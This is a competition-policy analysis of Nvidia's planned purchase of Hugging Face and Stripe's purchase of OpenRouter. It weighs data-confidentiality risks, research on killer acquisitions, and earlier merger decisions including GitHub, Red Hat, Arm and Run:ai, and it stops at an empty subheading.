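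By default, OpenRouter stores metadata about each request but not the prompt or the answer, apart from some safety exceptions. Customers who let it use their content get a 1 percent discount. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) give the company a permanent licence to the content of customers who opt in to logging, including the right to sell it in anonymous form. OpenRouter says it has never sold or licensed prompt data. The April version of its *Privacy Policy* (2025) allowed the company to share personal data with affiliates and with a buyer of the business.

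Large customers have better protection. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) treats the models a customer uses, its token counts and its requests as the customer's confidential information, which OpenRouter may not disclose to third parties without written consent. The confidentiality clause allows disclosure to employees, directors and "other representatives" who need to know, but doesn't mention a parent company, so a customer could argue that Stripe's sales staff have no right to the data. However, the agreement lets OpenRouter show the contract's terms confidentially to a potential buyer, so Stripe may have seen customers' negotiated prices before the deal closed.

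Privacy law protects individuals, so it offers limited help to companies. A developer's email address is personal data, but her employer's decision to test AMD's chips generally isn't. When OpenRouter announced its sale, it promised to treat all models equally and said its current commitments would not change, but it didn't address which Stripe employees could see customers' records. Nvidia's pledge that developers may choose their own hardware likewise doesn't limit what Nvidia may learn from their choice.

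Officials should ask which employees can search each platform's records and how the buyer plans to combine the platform's systems with its own. The obvious remedy is to require the buyer to keep the data separate, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was complying. Enforcement can also take years. The European Commission began investigating in 2019 whether Amazon used independent sellers' private sales data in its own retail business, and Amazon's promise to stop became binding only at the end of 2022.

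### What happened to Scale AI

Meta's investment in Scale AI is a useful example of how customers react when a competitor buys into their supplier. Scale employs people to label and write data for training models, so a laboratory's orders can reveal what it is trying to improve. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI laboratory, as MediaPost's *Watchdogs Seek FTC Probe Of Meta-Scale AI Deal* reports.

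Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts with Scale, according to Reuters reporting cited in a letter on the website of the consumer group Public Citizen, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI did too. Google's departure probably cost Scale the most, since Reuters had reported that Google planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year. OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence of a reaction to Meta because OpenAI had reportedly begun to reduce its orders before the deal. Within weeks Scale cut 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). Scale's management said the company had expanded too quickly, so the lost customers may explain only part of the cuts.

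On 7 August 2025 a coalition of eleven groups, by Public Citizen's count, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Meta's stake in a supplier. The coalition said that Meta had in effect bought the supplier and, Axios (2025) reported, that it had chosen the size of its stake to avoid review.

Public Knowledge's *FTC Letter on Meta Scale transaction* (2025) argues that Meta could raise its rivals' costs by controlling a critical input. It also argues that Meta gained a view of its rivals' plans and proprietary data, and cites the departure of Scale's customers as evidence. That evidence weakens the first argument, because if Google could leave within weeks, Scale was probably not critical to it. The second argument is much stronger, because customers left without waiting for proof that Meta had misused anything.

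Customers can thus punish a supplier for losing its neutrality, but this doesn't necessarily deter the buyer. Meta's stake lost value when the customers left, but Meta still had Wang and other people it had hired. Its rivals could no longer safely use one of the largest suppliers in the business, though the damage was limited because Surge AI, Mercor and others sold similar services and were eager for the work.

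Leaving Hugging Face would be harder than leaving Scale, because a laboratory would lose its main audience instead of only having to replace a contractor. A laboratory would probably keep its public models on Hugging Face and move its private work elsewhere. That would protect its secrets, but it would have to pay for a separate system and might wait longer for support for new models if it stopped showing them to Hugging Face's engineers. Officials could count the private repositories that companies have removed since Nvidia announced the deal, allowing for the effects of the July break-in.

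### What the targets might have become

A merger can also remove competition that doesn't exist yet. Hugging Face will probably never make chips, but it could have become a large seller of computing power on every make of chip. It already has the models, 200,000 companies as users, and a feature that sends requests to outside hosts. If it had shown customers the cheapest chip for each job and moved their models to it automatically, many would have stopped caring whose hardware they used. That would have put pressure on Nvidia's prices without a new chipmaker entering the market.

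OpenRouter threatens incumbents by making it easy for buyers to leave any laboratory or host. Stripe has no obvious reason to stop that. The purchase is more likely to reduce future competition in billing. OpenRouter already measures token use and collects money in advance, so it could have started billing its customers' own customers, as Stripe's Metronome does. Nobody has reported such a plan, so officials would need to look for one in OpenRouter's product documents. OpenRouter did write that its mission, neutrality and lead "make the story for independence strong", and that its volume had grown at least tenfold every year.

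Stripe was also a potential competitor to OpenRouter. It had launched Token Billing and was already helping companies route tokens. Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti (2020), in *"How Tech Rolls"*, use the term "reverse killer acquisition" for a deal in which a firm buys a product and gives up its own attempt to build one. The loss of competition in routing would be modest because many other companies offer the service. It would matter more if Stripe's documents showed that it had planned to charge much less than OpenRouter.

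American courts ask for strong evidence of what would have happened without the purchase. In 2023 a federal judge refused to stop Meta from buying Within, which made a virtual-reality fitness app. The Federal Trade Commission had argued that Meta would otherwise have built its own app. The judge required a "reasonable probability" of this, which he took to mean noticeably more than 50 percent, and found that the agency hadn't shown it.

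The government's case against Microsoft is closer to Hugging Face's situation. In 2001 the appeals court in Washington held that Microsoft had broken the law by suppressing Netscape's browser and Sun's Java software. Neither was an operating system, but both might have weakened Windows by letting programs run on any operating system. The court didn't require proof that they would have succeeded. Hugging Face's libraries might similarly weaken Nvidia by letting models run on any chip. But Nvidia has so far only agreed to buy Hugging Face, while Microsoft had already acted against Netscape and Java.

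A small chance of a large benefit is especially hard to fit into these tests. Suppose an independent Hugging Face had a 10 percent chance of lowering prices by 5 percent in a chip market worth $240 billion a year. Buyers would save $12 billion a year if that happened, so a deal that ended the chance would cost them $1.2 billion a year on average. A court that required a harm to be more than 50 percent likely would disregard this loss. In 2019, an expert panel led by the economist Jason Furman proposed that British officials weigh the size of a harm as well as its likelihood, but the British government did not adopt the idea. The arithmetic is sound, but lawyers can invent a small chance of a huge harm for almost any startup, and officials would have little evidence to reject it.

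### Killer acquisitions

A killer acquisition is a purchase in which the buyer shuts down the target's product to protect its own. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for such purchases among more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. They called a purchased project overlapping if the buyer already had one in the same therapeutic class that worked by the same biological mechanism. They compared how often overlapping projects and other purchased projects continued in development.

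The rate was 17.5 percent for projects without an overlap and 13.4 percent for those with one. To estimate how many purchases were killings, the economists assumed that a share *k* of the overlapping projects had no chance of development and that the rest did as well as the others:

13.4 = (1 − *k*) × 17.5

This gives *k* = 23.4 percent. Overlapping purchases made up 22.7 percent of the total, so about 5.3 percent of all purchases were killer acquisitions. Other assumptions raised the estimate to 7.4 percent. The drop in development was largest where the buyer faced little competition, and the suspicious deals clustered just below the American notification threshold.

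An innocent explanation is that buyers close overlapping projects to avoid duplicating work, and move the scientists and technology elsewhere. The economists checked this and found that few inventors stayed with the buyer, and those who did were no more productive. Their evidence for drugs is convincing.

It is much less clear how far the result applies to software. Two drugs with the same mechanism are obvious rivals, and a patent can keep others from copying the one that is discontinued. Software products change purpose, and a competitor can often rebuild one within months. A discontinued app may also survive as a feature of the buyer's product. But a platform with many users is hard to replace even if its code is simple, so shutting one down could do lasting harm.

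*Mergers in the Digital Economy* (Gautier and Lamesch, 2021) examined 175 purchases by Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft from 2015 to 2017. In about 60 percent of cases, the buyer stopped offering the target's product under its original name. Yet the study found only one likely killer acquisition, Facebook's purchase of the photo-filter app Masquerade. Most other targets hadn't competed with the buyer's main products, and the buyers seem to have wanted the targets' staff or technology.

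In *Big Tech Acquisitions*, Affeldt and Kesler (2021) studied about 50 Android apps that the same five firms had bought. The buyers discontinued half of them. The rest often became free but asked for more access to users' data. The sample is small, but it suggests that officials who check only whether a product survives can miss that it now asks for more access to users' data.

Economists also disagree about how these purchases affect other startups. *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) found that investment in similar companies fell after large software purchases by Google and Facebook. Prado and Bauer (2022) studied a larger set of purchases by big technology firms and found that venture funding rose for a while afterwards. Both findings could be right, since investors may avoid startups that would compete with a large firm but favour those that a large firm might buy.

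Neither of the 2026 deals looks like a plan to close the target. Nvidia promises to scale Hugging Face's platform and is paying to keep its staff. The more realistic risk is that Nvidia would neglect the software for rival chips. Officials could look for this by comparing Nvidia's plans for each project with the plans Hugging Face had before the talks.

### What a high price can show

A buyer with a strong position to protect can afford to pay more than anyone else. Suppose an incumbent earns $100 million a year without competition, and it and a new rival would each earn $40 million if they competed. An ordinary investor would pay for profits of $40 million a year. The incumbent would pay for $60 million, the amount it would lose if the rival stayed independent. The extra $20 million a year comes from customers.

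Nvidia's price of about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue fits this theory. At the late-2025 rate, one percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales is roughly $2 billion a year, or $1.5 billion of gross profit. If owning Hugging Face prevented a loss of that size, the purchase would pay for itself in under nine years, even if the site never made a profit.

But the $12.9 billion price fits harmless explanations equally well. If Hugging Face doubled its revenue every year for four years, it would reach $2.4 billion, and the price would be little more than five times that. The price is also only a little over three weeks of the buyer's data-centre sales, so the buyer may not have bargained very hard.

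For comparison, Stripe paid $7.5 billion for OpenRouter, about 54 times its estimated revenue, although Stripe has no comparable position in chips or models to protect. Fast-growing AI companies evidently sell for very high multiples even when the buyer lacks that motive.

Officials would learn more from the other bids than from the valuation multiple. If a company that sells no chips had offered almost as much for Hugging Face as Nvidia did, protecting chip sales could explain only a small part of Nvidia's price. If Nvidia paid twice what anyone else offered, officials should ask its managers why the site was worth so much more to them.

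## What authorities decided in earlier software and AI infrastructure deals

Officials reviewing Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face have to predict what Nvidia would do with a site that its competitors use. Officials made similar predictions about GitHub, Red Hat, Arm and Run:ai, and enough time has passed to check some of them. The European Commission cleared Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, IBM's of Red Hat and Nvidia's of Run:ai without conditions. Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn, Nvidia's of Mellanox and Broadcom's of VMware each required commitments to at least one authority. Nvidia abandoned its purchase of Arm after the US Federal Trade Commission challenged it.

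### Microsoft and GitHub

In June 2018 Microsoft agreed to pay $7.5 billion for GitHub, which had 28 million developers and 85 million code repositories, according to PYMNTS. GitHub is the closest precedent for Nvidia's deal because it was also a mostly free site with a huge audience and modest revenue. GitHub's European sales were below the EU thresholds, but Austria, Cyprus, Germany and the United Kingdom all had jurisdiction, so Microsoft could ask for a single review by the European Commission. The Commission's *Case M.8994* (2018) explains why officials approved the deal, five weeks after Microsoft formally notified it.

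The Commission did not choose a market definition for the GitHub deal because it would have cleared the deal under any definition it considered. It considered markets for all software development tools, for code hosting, for code editors and for cloud computing. Most customers who answered its questions said that a private repository could not replace a public one, and that hosting code on their own servers could not replace an online service. The Commission therefore looked at GitHub's share of several possible markets for code hosting.

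| Possible market | GitHub's share of users | Microsoft's share of users |
|---|---|---|
| All code hosting | 40–50 percent | 5–10 percent |
| Decentralised systems, including Git | 50–60 percent | 0–5 percent |
| Git only | 30–40 percent | 0–5 percent |
| Git, online | 40–50 percent | 0–5 percent |
| Git, on customers' own servers | 5–10 percent | 0–5 percent |

Git is a free program that records changes to code, and GitHub's hosting runs on it. GitHub's share should therefore rise when only Git-based services are counted, but in the table it falls. The figures come from two different user surveys, both supplied by the companies, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on either.

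In a market for all code hosting, Microsoft's purchase of GitHub would have raised the HHI by at least 400 points (2 × 40 × 5) and given Microsoft at least 45 percent of users. That would easily trigger today's American presumption of harm. But almost all customers with public repositories named GitLab and Bitbucket as their likely alternatives and didn't mention Microsoft. Microsoft's own hosting service mostly attracted corporate departments that already used its other software, while GitHub's users were mainly younger developers who preferred open-source tools. The market shares therefore exaggerated how much competition customers would lose. Nvidia could make the same argument about its small NGC catalogue.

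#### Why the Commission expected GitHub to stay open

Some companies that answered the Commission's questions were more worried about Microsoft's other products. They feared that Microsoft might make GitHub work better with its own programming tools than with competitors' tools, or push users towards its Azure cloud. They also feared that it might keep GitHub's data from rivals that could use it to improve their software.

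The Commission concluded that Microsoft would have little ability to do this. Git puts a full copy of a project and its history on each developer's computer, so the developer can upload it to another site. A rival cloud firm could also fetch code through Git, which GitHub didn't control. Many users also visited GitLab or Bitbucket. Moving a project rarely required much coordination, because nobody but the creator had contributed to most public repositories.

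Microsoft could have closed the interfaces through which other companies' programs read bug reports and proposed changes on GitHub, but the Commission found that it couldn't close them only to particular competitors. Closing them would have broken every tool that relied on them, including tools that GitHub's own customers wanted.

The Commission also thought Microsoft had good reason to keep GitHub open. Microsoft wanted to improve its poor reputation among open-source developers, some of whom influenced which cloud their employers bought. GitHub's revenue was tiny compared with Microsoft's, so the threat of losing it would not have deterred Microsoft much. But Microsoft's internal documents contained no plan to shut out rivals, and when it first considered buying GitHub, it had identified a risk that users would leave in large numbers.

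All the customers who gave an opinion said their developers would leave GitHub or ignore Microsoft's tools if Microsoft favoured its own products. But the question was hypothetical, and threatening to leave a service is often easier than leaving it. Google told officials that Microsoft was committed to open source and would not undermine GitHub's openness. This evidence is more persuasive because Google competed with Microsoft in cloud computing and had a reason to complain. The argument about reputation was reasonable in 2018, but it depended on Microsoft continuing to need developers' goodwill.

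#### GitHub since the purchase

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had promised that GitHub would "operate independently and remain an open platform", as Engadget (2018) reported. GitHub kept its own chief executive until August 2025, when Thomas Dohmke announced that he was leaving. Microsoft didn't replace him and moved GitHub's management into CoreAI, its AI engineering division. Microsoft didn't need the Commission's permission for this because the Commission had not made independence a condition of the deal.

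GitHub has mostly remained open to competing products. Developers can still send code from GitHub to Amazon's or Google's cloud. Copilot, GitHub's AI programming assistant, works in other companies' code editors. In October 2024, GitHub began offering Anthropic's and Google's models in Copilot alongside OpenAI's. The Commission seems to have been right on the main question of whether Microsoft would use GitHub to force developers onto Azure.

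The Commission's forecast about programming tools was less accurate. In 2019 GitHub released Actions, a built-in service that automatically tests and publishes code. Golzadeh, Decan and Mens (2022) studied 91,810 JavaScript projects on GitHub and found that Actions became the leading service of its kind in less than 18 months, while use of Travis CI, an independent rival, fell sharply. In 2018 customers had told the Commission that closer integration would not make them change tools, but they were thinking of integration that made rival tools worse. Many developers were happy to switch to Actions because it was convenient and free for public projects.

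Microsoft's ownership may not have caused this. GitHub had announced Actions three days before the Commission cleared the deal, and Travis CI hurt itself by cutting back its free service in 2020. Developers gained from having a good free tool. But officials who ask only whether a platform's new owner would block rivals can miss that a convenient built-in product could take those rivals' customers anyway.

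GitHub also owned Atom, a code editor that competed with Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. The Commission wasn't worried about this overlap, partly because Atom was open source and anyone could continue it if Microsoft stopped. GitHub shut Atom down in December 2022. Volunteers continued it as Pulsar, which has far fewer users than Microsoft's editor. The Commission was right that people could copy the code, but a copy maintained by volunteers put much less competitive pressure on Microsoft than a product with paid staff.

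The Commission's judgment about data has held up worse than its other judgments. It decided that GitHub's bug reports and proposed changes were not important to competition, partly because Microsoft had no concrete plans to use them. Less than three years later, GitHub introduced Copilot, which ran on an OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub. Bug reports matched with the changes that fixed them have since become standard material for training and testing AI systems that write software. But the Commission was right that Microsoft couldn't keep public code to itself. Hugging Face helped build The Stack, a large collection of public code from GitHub that other developers have used to train open models.

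Few users appear to have left because of the purchase. GitLab said it was importing ten times its usual number of projects when news of the deal came out, but GitHub kept growing and reported more than 180 million developers in October 2025. Some well-known projects have left since, including the programming language Zig, which moved to Codeberg, a German non-profit, in November 2025 after its leader complained about faults in GitHub Actions and GitHub's emphasis on AI. Total user numbers don't measure how common such departures are, because millions of newcomers would hide the loss of a few thousand experienced developers. Researchers would have to follow projects that were active before June 2018 and compare how many moved with how many would normally have moved or closed.

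### IBM and Red Hat

IBM announced in October 2018 that it would buy Red Hat for $34 billion. Red Hat's main product is Red Hat Enterprise Linux, an open-source operating system for servers. Customers pay for support, security fixes and assurance that their other programs will work with it. Many of Red Hat's partners sold servers or cloud services in competition with IBM, so the deal would make them depend on a competitor's subsidiary.

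The European Commission approved IBM's purchase of Red Hat on 27 June 2019 (*Case M.9205*, 2019). Both companies supplied middleware, which connects applications with databases and with one another, and system infrastructure software, which runs servers and data centres. The Commission expected strong competition to continue in all the markets it considered, according to CRN's *European Regulators Give Their Blessing To IBM-Red Hat Merger*.

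Officials and competitors had raised other concerns, according to Compass Lexecon (2019), a consultancy that advised IBM. They worried that IBM might bundle its products with Red Hat's, or make them work poorly with rivals' hardware and software. IBM might also restrict access to Red Hat's source code or influence open-source projects to weaken competitors.

The European Commission concluded that IBM and Red Hat together would not have enough market power to marginalise rivals by bundling products or making them less compatible. It added that Red Hat's success "significantly hinges on its neutrality". If customers and partners thought that Red Hat favoured IBM, they would turn to other open-source suppliers, and IBM would damage the business it had paid $34 billion for. The Commission also examined access to the source code, but evidently didn't see a serious risk there, since it cleared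 the deal without conditions.

Red Hat has since restricted access to the source code of Enterprise Linux. It had long published this code for everyone, and projects such as Rocky Linux and AlmaLinux used it to make free, nearly identical versions. On 21 June 2023 Red Hat announced that it would publish only the code for CentOS Stream, a preview of the next release. Paying customers can still get the exact source code. They may legally share much of it, but their contracts let Red Hat end their subscriptions if they do.

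In Red Hat's view, the change complies with the licences. The most important of them, the GNU General Public License, requires a company to give the source code to people who receive the program, but not to the general public. Software can therefore remain legally open source while its code becomes much less convenient to access. Among the competitors, AlmaLinux stopped promising an exact copy and aimed for compatibility instead, while Rocky Linux found other legal sources for the code. Oracle, SUSE and CIQ formed an association in August 2023 to publish code for compatible systems.

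Techrights' *European Commission fooled by IBM Red Hat merger risk to source code* (2024), a polemical blog post, argues that the Commission misjudged the danger. Red Hat's 2023 restriction on access to its source code supports some of this criticism. But the restriction mainly hurt companies that offered copies of Red Hat's product, and Red Hat had its own reasons to discourage them. In 2011, long before IBM owned it, Red Hat began publishing its changes to the Linux kernel in a form that was harder for Oracle to use. It might well have imposed the 2023 restriction even if it had stayed independent. The Commission's main forecast, that IBM would not make Red Hat's software work badly on rivals' machines, appears to have been correct. Customers can still run Enterprise Linux on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and on servers from many manufacturers.

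### Nvidia and Arm

Nvidia agreed in September 2020 to buy the British chip designer Arm from the Japanese investment company SoftBank for $40 billion. Arm licensed its designs and its instruction set, the basic commands that a processor understands, to companies that made their own chips. It didn't sell chips itself at that time. The Federal Trade Commission said the industry often called Arm its "Switzerland" because Arm licensed to everyone on neutral terms.

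The agency's four commissioners voted unanimously to challenge the deal on 2 December 2021, according to AIwire's *Are the Wheels Falling Off on the Nvidia-Arm Deal?* (2021), and an administrative trial was due to begin the following August. Skadden's *FTC Sues To Block $40 Billion Nvidia Acquisition of Arm* (2021) explains that the agency feared Nvidia would use its control of Arm to weaken the chipmakers that relied on Arm's designs, and was not objecting to a loss of competition between Nvidia and Arm.

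According to Constantine Cannon's *FTC seeks to maintain the neutrality of the Switzerland*, the FTC defined its markets by the chips that Arm's licensees made: advanced networking cards that take work off a server's main processor, central chips for driver-assistance systems in cars, and Arm-based processors for cloud firms. In each market, Nvidia sold or planned to sell a product that would compete with the licensees' products.

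#### Why Arm's neutrality mattered

Arm earned a fee on each chip that its licensees sold, so it gained when any of them did well. If Nvidia had owned Arm, it would have had to weigh that fee against the profit on its own chips. Suppose Arm earned $20 whenever a rival of Nvidia sold a server processor, and Nvidia could make $600 by selling its own instead. If Nvidia gave the rival worse support, it would lose $20 for each sale the rival lost, but it would still gain overall if it won more than one in 30 of those sales. The real figures would vary by product, but the profit on a complete chip is usually far larger than the licence fee.

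Arm also received confidential information from its licensees, which numbered more than a thousand. A company that wants support for a new processor has to tell Arm's engineers what it is building. Rappler reported in December 2021 that the Federal Trade Commission argued chipmakers would become reluctant to work so closely with Arm if Nvidia owned it. Chipmakers get less suitable designs when they tell Arm less about their plans. The agency also feared that Arm would stop developing technology that conflicted with Nvidia's interests.

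Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal in February 2022, before the trial began, so no judge ruled on the American agency's arguments. The British and European authorities also had in-depth investigations open, and the companies would have needed to persuade them too. Officials in several places were willing to fight to keep a supplier neutral, but a court might have wanted more proof that Nvidia would damage so valuable a licensing business.

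Nvidia designed its own Arm-based server processor, Grace, under a licence, without owning Arm. Grace competes with other licensees' chips. SoftBank listed Arm on the stock market in September 2023 but kept about 90 percent of the shares.

Arm stayed independent of Nvidia but hasn't remained completely neutral. In 2022 it sued Qualcomm, one of its largest licensees, over licence terms. In 2025 SoftBank bought Ampere, which sells Arm-based server processors, and Arm's chief executive said that Arm was considering making its own chips. When officials compare a merger with what would happen without it, they shouldn't assume that a neutral company will always stay neutral. But Arm in 2022 was much more neutral than it would have been as part of Nvidia, and chipmakers have had several more years to develop alternatives to it.

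### Nvidia and Run:ai

Nvidia agreed in 2024 to pay about $700 million for Run:ai, whose software divides work among AI chips. Nvidia later sued over Italy's referral of the deal to the Commission, not over the Commission's assessment of the deal's effect on competition.

According to a press release in EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*, the Commission examined the markets for data-centre GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, and for the software that manages work on them. The companies did not compete with each other, but customers need chips and software that work together. The Commission therefore asked whether Nvidia could make its chips less compatible with rival software, or Run:ai's software less compatible with rival chips.

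*EU watchdog probes potential Nvidia hardware bundling as it scrutinises Run:ai deal* (Foo, 2024) describes a questionnaire in which the Commission asked Nvidia's customers whether anyone had offered them discounts for buying software like Run:ai's together with hardware. It also asked how they would be affected if Nvidia made Run:ai's software open source. Nvidia said it had heard no complaints about the deal from customers, partners or competitors.

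In December 2024, when reviewing Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, the Commission found that Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs worldwide. But it concluded that Nvidia had neither the technical ability nor the incentive to make those chips incompatible with other companies' software. Widely used tools already made the chips work with that software, and Run:ai's competitors confirmed this. Those competitors stood to lose if Nvidia shut them out, so their answers are good evidence that they didn't think they depended on its goodwill.

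The concern about rival chips failed because Run:ai had no significant position in its market. Customers with AMD's chips could buy similar software from several other suppliers or write their own. MLex's *Details of Nvidia-Run:ai deal clearance published by EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission released a public version of its full decision the following April.

The US Justice Department, by contrast, was looking into whether Nvidia wanted to suppress Run:ai's technology, according to a Politico report that SiliconANGLE (2024) cites. Run:ai's software helps customers do the same work with fewer chips, which could reduce Nvidia's sales. Nvidia has evidently not suppressed the technology, because it still sells and updates the software. Customers who waste fewer chips also get more for their money, which may persuade them to buy Nvidia's chips.

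#### The objections of civil society groups

A coalition of civil society organisations asked the Commission to open an in-depth investigation. In its statement on the request, *Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Nvidia’s Planned Acquisition of Run:ai*, the Open Markets Institute warned that Nvidia could tie the software to its chips and deny it to AMD, Intel and the large technology firms that design their own chips. It also urged officials not to be misled by Nvidia's promise of open source, because technology companies often use the term in ways that strengthen their market power.

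After the European Commission cleared the deal, the Open Markets Institute's *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition* called it a way to build "an additional barrier" around Nvidia's chip business. ARTICLE 19's *European Commission* noted that most computing clusters in Europe already used Nvidia's GPUs and called for authorities to prohibit such purchases or require structural changes.

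The coalition had good reason to worry about Nvidia's power over chips, and the Commission agreed that Nvidia was probably dominant. But the coalition didn't show that many customers depended on Run:ai. If a dominant company buys a small product that customers can easily replace, the purchase may add very little to its power. The coalition's better argument was about the series of purchases. An authority that reviews each deal separately may approve ten small additions that together make rival chips considerably harder to use.

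#### What became of the open-source promise

Nvidia's spokesperson had said the company would open-source Run:ai as soon as regulators finished their work. Run:ai's founders repeated the plan when the deal closed on 30 December 2024. They said the software supported only Nvidia's GPUs, but open-sourcing it would make it available to the whole AI industry.

About three months later, Nvidia released the KAI Scheduler, the part of Run:ai that decides which jobs run on which chips. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code. Nvidia also continued to sell the full Run:ai platform, including the scheduler. According to Nvidia, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body that looks after open-source software for data centres, accepted the scheduler into its programme for early-stage projects in March 2026. CNCF's *The future of AI is community driven and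 open* (2026) says that this puts the project's future under community direction. The passage reads as Nvidia's own account, and the real test of that claim will be whether the community accepts changes that help AMD more than Nvidia.

The commercial product still supports only Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's *Support Matrix* for version 2.25 lists no other company's GPUs. A customer with AMD hardware can adapt the scheduler's code, but can't buy Run:ai and expect it to work. Nvidia has kept a substantial part of its promise, more than the Open Markets Institute expected, but it has not made the whole product available to all. The Commission can do nothing about this because the promise was never a condition of the clearance.

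### Slurm as a test of the same buyer

Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD in December 2025 is a more recent example of how Nvidia treats software that its rivals need. SchedMD's scheduling program, Slurm, runs on about 60 percent of the world's supercomputers. Run:ai was a small company in its market when Nvidia bought it, while Slurm was the leading product and already ran on many makes of chip. No authority has published a decision on the SchedMD deal, so the evidence comes mainly from users and Nvidia.

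In its announcement, Nvidia promised to keep Slurm open source and to support "a diverse hardware and software ecosystem". Cherney and Nellis, reporting for Reuters in April 2026, spoke to five people in AI and supercomputing who feared Nvidia would favour itself in small ways, for example by adding support for its own new chips first. One of them, an engineer, suggested comparing how quickly Nvidia adds support for AMD's chips due in late 2026 and for its own networking products. Other users had no immediate concern, and some hoped Nvidia would fund improvements they had wanted for years.

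Critics also pointed to Nvidia's 2022 purchase of Bright Computing, whose software manages groups of servers. They said the software still works with other companies' chips but that Nvidia has tuned it for its own, so users of other chips get worse performance unless they do extra work. Nvidia rejected this and said the software supports nearly any system. Neither side gave measurements, though an independent engineer could test the claim in a few days by running the same jobs on both makes of chip.

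Senator Warren raised the matter in a letter to the energy and defence secretaries, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She noted that Nvidia could distribute Slurm for free and still keep future features out of the open-source version. She also quoted an Air Force document which concluded that only SchedMD could provide the support one of its units needed. This suggests that customers can depend on a company's engineers even when they have all of its code.

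AMD released its own open-source scheduler, Spur, in July 2026. In *Spur*, Tyagi, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe it as compatible with Slurm and present it as a response to the needs of modern AI systems, not to Nvidia's purchase. Users now have another option if Nvidia neglects support for their hardware, but laboratories that have relied on Slurm for years will want to see Spur run reliably on large machines before they trust it.

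### How the earlier deals compare with Hugging Face and OpenRouter

| Earlier deal | Similarities to Hugging Face | Differences from Hugging Face | Comparison with OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and GitHub | Large free site whose files users can copy elsewhere | Microsoft was weak in cloud computing; Nvidia dominates AI chips | OpenRouter is even easier to leave |
| IBM and Red Hat | Open-source supplier that the buyer's competitors use | Red Hat earned enough for IBM to care about losing its customers | Customers rely on a running service, not on source code |
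| Nvidia and Arm | Same buyer; neutral supplier that learns rivals' plans | Chipmakers could not build Arm-based chips without Arm | Stripe doesn't compete with the hosts |
| Nvidia and Run:ai | Same buyer; same worry about compatibility with rival chips | Run:ai was small and had several good substitutes | Customers have many substitutes here too |

Nvidia will probably rely on the GitHub decision. It has a fair argument about model files, because developers can copy them and upload them elsewhere much as they can with code. The comparison is much weaker for software support. The Commission was reassured that Microsoft couldn't close GitHub's interfaces to selected competitors, but Hugging Face maintains separate code for different makes of chip, so Nvidia could neglect only the code for AMD chips.

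Microsoft's position in 2018 was also very different from Nvidia's today. The Commission dismissed one bundling concern because Microsoft had at most 15 percent of the cloud market, and it found that Microsoft needed to win over developers who disliked it. Nvidia has about 85 percent of its market, and most AI developers use its products, so it has less goodwill to gain from treating AMD's users well and more sales to protect. Two of the main reasons the Commission trusted Microsoft therefore don't apply to Nvidia, though this doesn't prove that Nvidia would treat AMD's users badly.

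IBM had a financial reason to protect Red Hat's neutrality that Nvidia mostly lacks with Hugging Face. Red Hat's yearly revenue of about $3.4 billion was roughly 4 percent of IBM's, while Hugging Face's $150 million is about 0.07 percent of Nvidia's yearly data-centre sales. Red Hat's licences also require it to give customers the source code of much of its software, whereas the Apache licence of Hugging Face's Transformers library would let Nvidia release later versions without source code. Nvidia has given no sign that it wants to do that, and existing versions would remain free to copy.

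The case against the Arm deal is the best precedent for worries about confidential information. Chipmakers and AI laboratories show unreleased work to Hugging Face's engineers for much the same reason that Arm's licensees did, and they might become just as cautious about sharing it. But AMD can sell chips without Hugging Face, so an American agency that copied the earlier complaint would have more trouble proving that Nvidia could do serious damage. The agency could still define markets as the Federal Trade Commission did, by starting with the chips whose buyers might suffer.

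Opponents of the Hugging Face deal can cite the finding in the Run:ai decision that Nvidia is probably dominant in data-centre GPUs. The Commission would have to check this again with new figures, but Nvidia's position has hardly weakened since. The Commission cleared the Run:ai deal because there were several similar products. That reasoning is harder to apply to Hugging Face, which is the main place where developers find open models and whose Transformers library is still the usual starting point.

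The precedents are more helpful to Stripe. OpenRouter's customers can switch at least as easily as GitHub's could, and they have as wide a choice as Run:ai's had. Stripe has no chips or models to favour, so the arguments against the Arm deal hardly apply. GitHub Actions is the most relevant warning. Stripe could make its own billing software the most convenient choice for OpenRouter's customers without blocking rival billing companies, which might still lose business as Travis CI did. Officials would then have to work out whether customers had simply chosen a better product.

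The GitHub decision also suggests a better question for the Hugging Face review. In 2018 officials asked customers what they would do if GitHub became worse for everyone who used competing tools. They could now ask companies that run only Nvidia's chips whether they would leave Hugging Face if support for AMD's chips arrived six weeks late. If those companies say they would stay, the threat of losing users won't protect AMD.

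## Weighing the benefits and what would happen without the deal

Competition authorities compare the expected effects of a merger with the counterfactual, which is what would probably happen to the target and the market without the deal. Suppose officials expect software support for AMD's chips to arrive six weeks late if Nvidia owns Hugging Face. If an independent Hugging Face would have been two weeks late anyway because it had too few engineers, the merger would add only four weeks of delay.

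To judge what would happen without a deal, authorities usually assume that competition would continue as it is, unless the evidence supports a different assumption. Two abandoned deals show how much the outcome can vary. Adobe gave up its $20 billion purchase of Figma, a maker of design software, in December 2023 after British and European officials objected. Figma listed its shares in July 2025 at a valuation close to Adobe's offer. Amazon dropped its purchase of iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, in January 2024, and iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Hugging Face looks much more like Figma, which was growing quickly when its deal collapsed, than iRobot, whose sales had been falling for some time.

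### What Hugging Face might have done instead

#### Independence with new investment

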